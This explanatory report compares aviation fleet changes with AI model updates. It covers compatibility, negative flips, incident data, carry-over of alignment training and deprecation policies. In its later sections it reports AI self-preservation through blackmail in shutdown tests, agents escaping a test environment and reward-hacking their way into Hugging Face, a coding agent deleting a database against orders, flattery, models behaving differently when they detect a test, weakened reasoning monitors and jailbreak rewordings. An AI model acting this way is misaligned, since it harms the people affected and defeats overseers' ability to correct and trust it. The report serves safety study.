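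Mixed fleets can also weaken a mental model without replacing it with a wrong one. In March 2009, an Emirates first officer at Melbourne entered a take-off weight of 262.9 tonnes instead of 362.9 into a laptop, which calculated speeds and engine power for a much lighter aircraft. The crew didn't notice, and the A340 ran off the end of the runway before taking off, hitting a light and several antennae. According to Aviation Safety Network, investigators found that mixed-fleet flying had exposed the pilots to such a wide range of weights and speeds that they were less able to recognise an unreasonable figure. Other crews have missed similar typing errors, so mixed fleets probably worsen an existing weakness. Australia's transport safety investigator, ATSB (2011), asked industry bodies to help crews form better expectations, and Airbus developed software that warns crews when the speeds don't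 fit the weight.

Someone who uses several AI models at once may likewise never learn what to expect from any of them. Learning is harder still if the app chooses the model. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new models, paraphrases a user who complained that the system overrode their choice of model and selected one itself.

### Differences training and type ratings

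A type rating is an entry on a pilot's licence that allows the pilot to command a particular type of aircraft. Two variants under one type certificate can have the same type rating, and aircraft from one manufacturer with different certificates can have a common type rating, if they are similar enough. A pilot qualified on one aircraft then needs only differences training to fly the other.

The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025) explains how the US regulator decides what training pilots need for a new aircraft. The manufacturer lists the differences between the new aircraft and one that pilots already know. Training requirements range from level A, the lightest, to level E. Unless analysis alone shows that the two aircraft handle alike, pilots with no training on the new one fly selected manoeuvres in the old aircraft and then in the new one. If they fail because the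 handling differs too much, the new aircraft gets level E and a separate type rating. If they pass, another test checks whether the proposed training works. This test includes flights with typical weather, routes and air traffic control, because a short check covers only part of what a pilot may meet.

The 2025 version responds partly to the law Congress passed after the 737 MAX crashes. For larger airliners, the test pilots now include airline pilots with varying levels of experience, some from foreign airlines. The process still starts with the manufacturer's list of differences, so pilots may get too little training on any that the manufacturer leaves out or plays down. An AI developer would have more trouble writing such a list, since retraining can change a model's answers to any question.

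Airlines like common ratings because they cut training costs and simplify scheduling. The pilots' federation IFALPA's *Mixed Fleet Flying* (2015) opposes mixed-fleet flying on the grounds that it can strain the margin of safety. *The Common/Same Type Rating* (1989) warns that the wish for a shared rating, and so for similar cockpits, can delay new technology, including technology that improves safety.

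Pilots do much of their relearning before they carry passengers, whereas users of a new AI model usually relearn while doing real work. In *The use of total simulator training in transitioning air-carrier pilots*, a field study of 135 trainees moving to the 727 or the DC-10, those who practised landings in a simulator performed about as well as those who practised in the aircraft.

### An adviser that got better and made the team worse

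The clearest experiment on AI updates is in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019). People hired online played a game in which an AI adviser named Marvin classified objects as defective or not. They could accept Marvin's answer, which earned them 4 cents if it was right and lost them 16 cents if it was wrong, or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing.

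The right answers were random, so players could not learn to judge the objects. They could learn only which kinds of objects Marvin got wrong. For instance, Marvin might always be wrong about blue squares. The game showed the result after each choice, so an attentive player could spot the pattern and use "compute" for those objects.

At first, Marvin was right 80% of the time. A player who accepted everything would earn nothing on average, because 0.80 × 4 − 0.20 × 16 = 0. A player who knew exactly when Marvin was wrong would earn 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object. All the profit therefore came from the player's mental model of when Marvin was wrong.

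After 75 of the 150 objects, an update made Marvin right 85% of the time. For some players the update was compatible, so Marvin was wrong only about some of the objects it had got wrong before, such as small blue squares. For others the update was incompatible, and Marvin also made mistakes on objects it had previously got right. For another group, Marvin became more accurate but kept the same error pattern.

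Players who got the compatible update did better than they would have without one. Those who got the incompatible update did worse, even though Marvin was more accurate, because they had to learn a new pattern. Their performance dropped after the update and then settled again.

The payments show how large the drop could be. The table gives the average earnings per object in the extreme case where all of the updated Marvin's mistakes are new.

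| Player's strategy | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 cents | 1.0 cent |
| Keep avoiding the old mistakes | 3.2 cents | 0.2 cents |
| Know the current mistakes exactly | 3.2 cents | 3.4 cents |

Players who had learned the old pattern perfectly would now earn less than players who had learned nothing, because they would compute answers themselves when Marvin was now right and accept his answers when he was now wrong. The update could add at most 0.2 cents per object, and new mistakes on 1% of objects would cost that much until the players noticed them.

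The game made relearning unusually easy because players found out about each mistake at once and "compute" was never wrong. A doctor who accepts a wrong prediction may not find out for months, if ever. However, the fourfold penalty made mistakes more serious in the game than they are in many everyday uses of AI.

### Compatibility and negative flips

Bansal and colleagues define an update's compatibility score as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose an old model is right on 90 of 100 cases, and the new one corrects 5 of its mistakes but gets 2 of the 90 wrong. The new model is right on 93 cases, and its compatibility score is 88/90, or about 98%. The negative flip rate is the share of all cases that went from right to wrong, which here is 2/100, or 2%.

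Compatibility and negative flip rate can't be calculated from accuracy alone. A model that fixed all 10 old mistakes but got 7 previously right answers wrong would also score 93, but its compatibility would be 83/90, or 92%, and its negative flip rate would be 7%. Neither measure reflects how serious the new mistakes are.

Some negative flips do no harm because the user was already checking those cases. Bansal and colleagues therefore call an update locally compatible with a person's mental model if the new version is right in every case where the old one was right and the person trusted it. The same update may be compatible for one person but not for another.

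To test whether ordinary retraining produces compatible updates, the researchers trained two versions of programs that predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, the first on 200 examples and the second on 5,000. The second version always scored better on a standard accuracy measure, but it kept only 40% to 76% of the first version's right answers, depending on the task and method. These figures are a poor guide to flip rates in deployed language models, which have been measured separately, because the first version was crude and the increase in data was large.

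A developer can trade some accuracy for compatibility. During training, a program tries to minimise a loss L, which measures how wrong its predictions are. Bansal and colleagues add a second term:

L_c = L + λ_c D.

The term D, which they call dissonance, counts the loss a second time for every example that the old version got right. Training therefore penalizes a new error more heavily than one the old version also made, and λ_c sets how much more. In their tests, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, but pushing for high compatibility reduced it more. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), Martinez, Gal and colleagues adapted the penalty to individual users and improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 20% on average, and by up to 300% for some users. Applying the method to a chatbot would be harder, because many questions have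 no single right answer.

### After a language model changes

Nobody seems to have published a controlled experiment that replaces a language model while people are using it and measures how often they accept the replacement's new mistakes. The closest evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns notices, explanations and trust in general.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) reports earlier findings that users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse, and that just telling them about an update can help restore trust after a failure. If people assume that an update is an improvement, a notice could make them trust the system more when they need to check it more carefully.

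How much people say they trust a model is also an unreliable guide to how much they rely on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that breaks a language model's answers about research papers into separate claims and shows the evidence for each. The 26 participants said they trusted the model less with the tool than without it, but their reliance on the model did not differ significantly. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

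Explanations have mixed effects. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews experiments showing that explanations can make people rely on AI more without improving their decisions, and that citations can increase trust even when they support an answer poorly. Access to the sources may help people spot wrong answers. Making people think before they see the AI's advice can reduce overreliance, but it takes effort.

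### OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, which was something like an uncontrolled experiment. Users protested, and the company brought GPT-4o back. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026).

Much of the protest was about attachment. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o and found signs of a personal bond with the model in 402 of them, or 27%. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which covers Japanese and English speakers, includes a comment from a Japanese user who had cried all morning. Campaign posts come mostly from people upset enough to write them, so the 27% can't be generalised to all users.

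Other users had lost ways of working. They had learned GPT-4o's quirks, written prompts for it and built routines around its answers. In 93 posts, people expressed both this kind of dependence and a personal bond with the model. Version pinning helped only partly, because OpenAI had never released a dated copy of the later GPT-4o. The newest fixed version a business could request was from November 2024.

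These losses were real, but neither is evidence that GPT-5 was less safe. OpenAI had already reversed one GPT-4o update because it made the model too agreeable. It also listed less unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements, though it had an interest in presenting its new model as safer. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that attachment can be a safety problem, because users may fight to keep a model that influences them. The abrupt switch could also have harmed people who relied on GPT-4o for emotional support, even if GPT-5 was safer.

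Some complaints were closer to the problem in Bansal and colleagues' game. One Reddit user in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* had used GPT-4o to critique fiction and found it sharp, but GPT-5 made things up twice in one session and commented on a story it had clearly not read. This user noticed the errors, but someone who trusted the new model as much as the old one might not have. A single complaint can't show that such errors became more common, and nobody seems to have compared how often the same users accepted wrong answers before and after the switch.

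### Whether a better model makes up for relearning

The most obvious reply is that a better model helps more than relearning hurts, and aviation offers some support for this. Two management pilots who alternated every six months between the 737 and the more automated 767 almost always had a noticeably lower workload in the 767, according to measurements from 73 flights published by the Flight Safety Foundation (1992). But a lower workload doesn't necessarily mean safer flying, and these two pilots may have adapted unusually well.

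Whether the reply holds for AI depends on how well users were catching the old model's mistakes. The model in the earlier example improves from 90 right answers out of 100 to 93 by fixing 5 mistakes and making 2 new ones. If a user catches a share s of the old mistakes and, at first, none of the new ones, the number of mistakes that get past the user changes from 10(1 − s) to 5(1 − s) + 2.

The update helps immediately if s is below 60%. Someone who never checks anything goes from 10 undetected mistakes to 7, while someone who caught 90% of the old mistakes goes from 1 to 2.5. The update is therefore worst at first for the most careful users, who may include the professionals whose checking protects everyone else. Once someone who caught 90% of the old model's mistakes learns to catch 90% of the new model's, 0.7 go undetected, compared with 1 before the update.

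How long users take to adjust to a new model depends on how soon they get feedback. A programmer whose code fails within minutes may adjust within days, but a lawyer who learns of a missed clause a year later will probably be using a different model by then.

A notice would help more if it showed users where to look for errors. Microsoft's design guidelines (2020) recommend updating cautiously and notifying users about changes, but an accountant who reads only "new model" won't know to start checking for missing clauses. A developer could run the old and new versions on the same cases and publish the kinds of task on which the new one had become less reliable. The developer would need to make a new list for each version, since *The Moving Target* (2026) found that a model's scores on trust tests should not be assumed to hold for later generations.

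## What changes and what persists between deployed AI versions

To find out whether AI models have an accident hump, researchers would need to know which version failed in each accident, when its developer released it, and how much people were using it at the time. Public databases of AI incidents contain very little of this information.

### What the incident databases record

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compares four general databases with its own registry, which covers AI agents (models that use tools and act with some independence).

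| Database | What counts as an entry | What it mainly records |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An incident, linked to public reports | Harms, with optional further categories |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | An incident or hazard, from groups of news stories | Harm, severity, people affected, place |
| AIAAIC | An incident or controversy | Risk, harm, sector, system, governance |
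| MIT AI Incident Tracker | An AI Incident Database entry, classified again | Cause, type of risk, severity |
| Agent Incident Registry | An event or a demonstrated weakness | How the agent failed, its safeguards, the outcome |

None of the five has a main category for model version, release date or amount of use, although the text of an entry may name the model. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) describes a cleaned-up copy of the AI Incident Database that lists the company, the system and the cause. But a system name such as "ChatGPT" covers a long series of model versions. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposes a reporting form for AI security incidents with a field for the exact version, which would solve that part of the problem. Amount of use is harder to get, because usually only the developer knows it.

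The databases also define incidents differently. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near misses, while the OECD requires actual harm and separately lists events that could plausibly lead to harm as hazards. A near miss could therefore raise the AI Incident Database's count but not the OECD's incident count.

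The Agent Incident Registry holds 487 records from 2022 to 2026. In 336 of them a generative AI agent did something itself, and 81 of those (24%) involved real harm. That share mostly reflects who reports what, rather than how often agents fail. Researchers who demonstrate a weakness rarely hurt anyone, whereas news stories are usually about harm. One website was the first source for 75 of the 336 records. None of those 75 involved real harm, and excluding them raises the share to 31%. Kumar and colleagues say the registry can't be used to estimate failure rates, and that NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation has the same limitation. But aviation also has complete counts of accidents and departures, which have no public equivalent for AI.

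### A count with a denominator

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, and found no others of similar severity. This is one of the few published incident counts that include a measure of exposure.

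The four incidents amount to one per 120 million transcripts, but most of those transcripts recorded work in which no such incident could have happened. All four came from tests by one outside partner, who had connected the models to the internet by mistake. Anthropic had first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have had internet access, and found three of the incidents, or one per 47,000. Changing the denominator this way raises the rate about 2,500-fold. Neither figure measures how often such incidents happen in ordinary customers' use.

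Such information can also arrive late. The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic found it only in August, after releasing Opus 4.6 and three further Opus models. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, had documented 44 incidents involving agents by the summer of 2026 and wants developers to track such incidents systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

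### How counts can mislead

Self-driving cars allow a direct test of how well public incident reports reflect the real number of accidents. California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days, and their mileage once a year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these official reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies on media coverage. The monthly counts were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting did not strengthen the correlation much.

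They then divided the database's incidents by the miles driven. Incidents per month had stayed flat while incidents per million miles fell, which they take as a sign that more driving, not more dangerous driving, accounts for the incidents. That may be right, but the decline could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

Entries about self-driving cars reached the database an average of 170 days after the event, although a few very late ones may have raised that average. Anthropic's apps offered Claude Opus 4.1 for slightly less than 170 days. With such delays, a new version would look safe at first because the reports had not come in. Press attention has the opposite effect, since journalists are more likely to write about a failure in the week of a launch than four months later, and this could make a hump appear in the data where there is none.

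Growing use can also hide a real hump. Suppose a new version causes two accidents per million tasks in its first month and one per million after that. If people give it one million tasks in the first month, three million in the second and five million in the third, it causes two, three and five accidents in those months. The count rises every month even though the accident rate halved after the first month.

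A developer with good records could do much better. If use is steady over four months and the accident rate in the first month is double the later rate, the first month would have 40% of the accidents instead of 25%. The developer would need about 70 accidents to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. That would be a lot of serious accidents for one version, but a widely used product could easily have that many minor failures. The developer could also combine data from several versions if it assumed that their humps had similar shapes.

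### The same tests on successive versions

Accident rates by version are not available, so the best evidence comes from giving successive versions the same tests. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks that included mathematics, programming and sensitive questions. *Version Drift*, an essay on why evaluations go out of date, reports that they found substantial differences but, as outsiders, could not establish the cause.

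Critics replied that some of the tests measured format rather than ability. In the programming test, for example, the June version of GPT-4 often put extra marks around its code, so the code would not run until they were removed, even if the program was sound. The critics were right that this did not show a loss of skill, but a business's software would still have failed if it ran the code automatically.

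*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested four models, and later a newer model from each of the same developers, on 726 prompts. Professional testers had written the prompts to provoke harmful answers about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Half of the prompts included an image, and the rest were text only. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

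| Older and newer model | All prompts | Text only | With an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 30% → 26% | 9% → 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 12% → 20% | 5% → 19% |
| Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 63% → 60% | 61% → 50% |
| Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 31% → 33% | 47% → 35% |

The newer GPT and Claude models did worse overall, and the newer Pixtral and Qwen models did better. GPT-5 was slightly harder than GPT-4o to attack with text but three times as easy to attack with images. This may be because GPT-5 understands images better, including harmful requests hidden in them, although the study can't confirm this.

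The increases are less certain than they look, because different people judged the two generations and some of the change may come from the judges. The paper also gives lower rates for the older GPT and Claude models elsewhere, which would make the increases larger. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright much less often. A model that refuses everything is safe by this measure but useless, so part of the increase may come from making the models more helpful.

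The four developers ranked in the same order in both generations, with Claude the hardest to attack, followed by GPT, Qwen and Pixtral. A predecessor's record therefore has some predictive value, but perhaps less than the stable order suggests. Predicting each newer model's rate from its predecessor's would have given an average error of 7.5 percentage points, compared with about 11 for predicting the older generation's average for all four. The comparison covers only four pairs, and the newer models were not immediate successors. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among others, between the two Claude models in the study.

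Behaviour seems steadier when nobody is attacking the model so deliberately. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested several families of models on ToxiGen, a collection of statements about demographic groups. Unnecessary refusals rose from 6.6% in Llama-2-7B to 8.6% in Llama-3.1-8B, while harmful answers stayed below 0.12%. The study found that models resembled others in their family more than they resembled models from other families, even over several generations, and attributes this mainly to the safety training each developer gives its models after the initial training. It concludes that one version is reasonably representative of its family.

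This may be true of averages, but users and developers also need to know about individual cases. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) slightly reworded requests that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had refused, without changing their meaning. Both models still refused more than 94% of the time, but for about a third of the original requests, at least one rewording got past the refusal. So when two versions have nearly the same refusal rate, nobody can tell from that rate whether they fail on the same requests.

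### How many negative flips an update causes

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Average scores give a range for how common these flips are. If the figures from Ford and colleagues are read as shares of prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed on 19% of prompts and its predecessor on 9%. Negative flips then made up between 10% of prompts, if the new model also failed wherever the old one did, and 19%, if their failures did not overlap. The range for GPT is 8% to 27%. For Pixtral it is 0 to 38%, even though the newer model was safer overall.

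Only a prompt-by-prompt comparison can narrow these ranges. Yan and colleagues made such comparisons for image classifiers in 2021 and reduced negative flips by training the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the images the old one had classified correctly. In 2024 a group at Apple adapted the idea to language models with MUSCLE, which adds a small component to the new model and trains that component for compatibility with the old model. MUSCLE cut negative flips by up to 40% in updates such as the one from Llama 1 to Llama 2.

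A further complication is that a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model fails at random 6% of the time on any given prompt. If a tester runs it twice, it will succeed the first time and fail the second in 0.94 × 0.06 = 5.6% of cases. These look like negative flips, even though the model hasn't changed. If the model always fails on the same 6% of prompts, a repeat run produces no such flips. A tester therefore has to compare two runs of the old version first, and attribute to the update only the flips beyond the number found in that comparison.

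*Version Drift* adds that a score can also change because someone has corrected the scoring program or replaced the AI model that grades the answers. It recommends keeping one set of tests fixed to detect changes and adding new tests in a separate set to find problems the old ones miss.

### Alignment training that carries over

Developers use alignment training to make a model behave as they intend. If the effects of this training extend well beyond the training examples, a lesson from one model's failures could protect later models against failures nobody has seen yet.

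In 2025, Anthropic researchers put models in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which an agent could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's post *Teaching Claude why*. In the technical version of that post, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that gaps in the safety training were largely responsible. Almost all of that training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. This had been enough while people mainly used Claude for chatting, but the method Anthropic carried over from earlier models did not cover work as an agent with tools.

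The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training and tested it on three dilemmas, involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples, with better ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
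| More of these | 85 million | 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The last kind of training was the least like the tests, since the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. It matched the results of 28 times as much training on dilemmas like those in the tests, and did better on a broader audit of the model's behaviour. The quality of the answers was critical. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

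Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had the broader training. Anyone who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the two models were equally safe.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports that Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on a measure of misalignment, but 8% when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with noticing that it was being tested. If each new version is better at recognising tests, this could partly explain why scores improve from one version to the next.

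Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published, another Anthropic researcher, Lindsey (2026), gave a less encouraging account in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues had to try many kinds of training to find a few that worked broadly, and their most obvious first attempt barely worked, so their successes are some of the exceptions to the usual pattern Lindsey describes.

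Both are mainly about whether training carries over from one situation to another in the same model. When a model is replaced, the training also has to work on a different model. The evidence for that is thinner but fairly good. Anthropic says it has used the new methods on every Claude model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, and every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 up to the post's publication in May 2026 had a perfect score on the blackmail test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to develop training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger, though working on a larger model doesn't necessarily mean they would work on a later one.

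Carry-over looks close to 100% on the blackmail test, but these results provide little evidence about carry-over for failures that a developer has not thought to test. Most of the uncertainty about carry-over therefore concerns unknown failures, as it did with the Comet's cabin and the 737 MAX.

### What a developer keeps

The table sorts the main kinds of safety knowledge by how they fare when a new version arrives.

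| Kind of knowledge | After a replacement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test suites | The developer can run them again | They cover only some kinds of failure |
| Training data and methods | The developer can apply them again | The effect may differ |
| Filters and monitors | They still run | They may catch less |
| Known types of attack | They remain worth testing | Attackers keep them too |
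| Exact failure cases | Some stop failing and others start | Small changes in wording matter |
| Tuned instructions | Users may have to rewrite them | Old ones can make a new model worse |
| Findings about a model's internal workings | Researchers have to check them again | They describe one set of weights |

Test suites probably carry over best from one version to the next, and their gaps carry over with them. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for AI agents, and found that an attacker initiates the failure in every test. Their registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. In one, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database while under instructions to change nothing. A developer could run InjecAgent on every new version for years and learn little about such failures.

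A monitor can become less effective when the model it watches is replaced, even if nobody changes the monitor, whereas an aircraft's warning system does not usually get worse when the airline buys a better aircraft. Many monitors read the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The same monitor would then reveal less of what the newer model was doing.

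Attackers also benefit from what carries over between versions. The testers in the study by Ford and colleagues wrote their prompts before the study included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet the prompts worked better against these models than against the ones they replaced. The study therefore shows little sign of the quiet period that sometimes follows a new software release.

Findings about a model's internals are the least likely to carry over to a new version. Researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests by subtracting a particular pattern from its internal activity. Another model has different weights, so they would have to search for the pattern again, though they would know what to look for. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that monitoring such internal features could eventually show whether a model's safety mechanisms have survived an update, but notes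 that present methods describe a fixed model and are not well suited to tracking changes.

A fault can also persist between versions after the developer has identified it. Anthropic attributed its 2026 security incidents partly to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both in the reports it publishes with new models, as its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges, but the faults still carried over from one version to the next.

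### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI reversed its April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users. This case helps to separate the effects of a new version from those of new abilities and weak safeguards.

New abilities explain very little of this fault, which came with the new weights and disappeared when OpenAI restored the old ones. The name, users and tasks stayed the same, so the case is about as close as AI comes to a new aircraft on an old route. This makes it the clearer of the two examples of harm from replacement itself.

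The fault reached users because the safeguards were weak. In a review published that May, OpenAI said that its standard tests had looked good and that users who tried the update early seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, and none of the tests it used to decide on a launch specifically measured flattery. Such a test was possible, since flattery was already a known weakness of language models. OpenAI said it would add one, which can be run on every later version.

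Experience with deployed models can make later versions worse. OpenAI said that it had begun using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as an additional training signal, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The ratings came from real users of earlier versions, but users often like being agreed with, so training on their ratings can reward flattery.

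### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that an internal research prototype led the effort and that GPT-5.6 Sol took part. The agents had been given cybersecurity problems, some of which may have been impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that hundreds of agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board, mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring system.

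This should not count as an accident in the early service of GPT-5.6 Sol, because the agents were not working for customers and ran without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products. The closest aviation parallel is the A330 test-flight crash that Boeing leaves out of its accident rates.

Newness explains part of what happened. OpenAI found that unintended communication between agents had risen sharply during training, so experience with earlier models gave limited warning of it. But the underlying fault, reward hacking, was old. Developers have long known that models trained to earn a reward may find ways to get it without doing the task. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but that some still go uncaught, especially as training tasks become more complex and models more capable. So correcting individual cases in one model did not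 remove the tendency from the next.

Weak safeguards explain more. OpenAI's test environment did not keep the agents off the internet, and its monitoring did not alert the researchers in time. Related activity began in May, and the company accepts that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. The main part of the attack began on 8 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were responsible. When it released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, it did not know what the model was doing in OpenAI's own tests.

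Anthropic's four incidents also suggest that newness was not the main cause. They involved more than one Claude model over several months, but all came from the same partner's faulty test setup. Incidents caused mainly by newness should have clustered around one new version instead. Four incidents are too few to settle the matter, and Anthropic's models also showed faults that a better-behaved model would not have had.

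New abilities made the outcome at OpenAI much more serious. An older model in the same environment might also have tried to cheat, but it would probably have got less far. An unchanged test environment that contained the previous model may therefore fail to contain the next one. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that stronger security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

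## Providers' and regulators' rules on changing versions

AI developers decide when to release a new model, but their customers can often put off using it, and some regulators require new evidence when a product changes.

### Dated versions and moving names

Businesses usually reach AI models through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Each request includes a model's name. A dated name such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20 refers to one model version, while a moving name refers to whichever version the provider currently assigns to it. According to Google, gemini-flash-latest switched to Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. A business that used this name throughout got two new models in four months without changing its software.

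A model name without a date doesn't always switch to a newer version. Anthropic's claude-opus-4-5, for example, is a shorter name for claude-opus-4-5-20251101, and both will stop working on the same day. (The date in a name can be earlier than the launch, which for this version was on 24 November 2025.) The naming can confuse developers. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one asked whether gpt-5-mini would keep working after its dated version was shut down. OpenAI now lists both names for shutdown on 11 December 2026.

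Version pinning also depends on how the provider handles requests for a withdrawn model. Anthropic's API returns an error, while Google has often sent the requests to a newer model, as it did with Gemini 3.7 Flash on 8 October 2026. An error can stop a customer's product, but the customer finds out immediately. Rerouting usually keeps the product running, but a customer who missed the notice may not realise that the product now depends on a model they haven't tested.

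### How long versions last

The providers promise different amounts of notice. The table draws on Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, on OpenAI's equivalent page and on Google's release notes.

| Provider | Notice before withdrawal | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for most models, 3 months for specialised variants and image models, sometimes only 2 weeks for previews | Less if safety or legal compliance requires it; some customers may be able to pay for continued access |
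| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Cloud companies that run Claude themselves set their own dates |
| Google | From none to about three and a half months in recent cases | Its service for large organisations can keep a model longer |

Providers' stated notice periods don't fully predict how much notice they give. In October 2026 OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, half its stated minimum, without citing a safety or compliance reason. Anthropic gave between 60 and 62 days in all five of its 2026 notices, but had given more than six months for Claude Opus 3 the year before.

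The next table gives the time from release to withdrawal for some versions. The Google dates come partly from Google Cloud's list of retired models and partly from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. The shutdown date for OpenAI's search model comes from *Deprecation notice*, a forum post that reproduces an email from OpenAI.

| Version | Released | Withdrawn from the API | Days available | Days of notice |
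|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 360 | 114 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 365 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 427 | 61 |
| GPT-4o search preview | 11 March 2025 | 23 July 2026 | 499 | About 90 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (planned) | 491 | 183 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, first version | 24 May 2024 | 24 May 2025 | 365 | |
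| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 481 | 103 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | 1 December 2026 | 532 | 29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 18 November 2025 | 9 March 2026 | 111 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 142 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 56 | 0 |

For the last two, the release notes first mention the withdrawal on the day it took effect. Google had launched Gemini 3.7 Flash at an introductory price meant to last until the end of the year. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google described in October as its most capable model, will have lasted 63 days when rerouting begins on 15 December.

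Except for these recent Google models, a version typically lasts 12 to 18 months in the API. Anthropic plans to keep each of its current main models for at least a year after launch, so a business can skip several versions of Opus even though a new one has appeared about every 60 days. Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 lasted less than half as long in the consumer apps as in the API.

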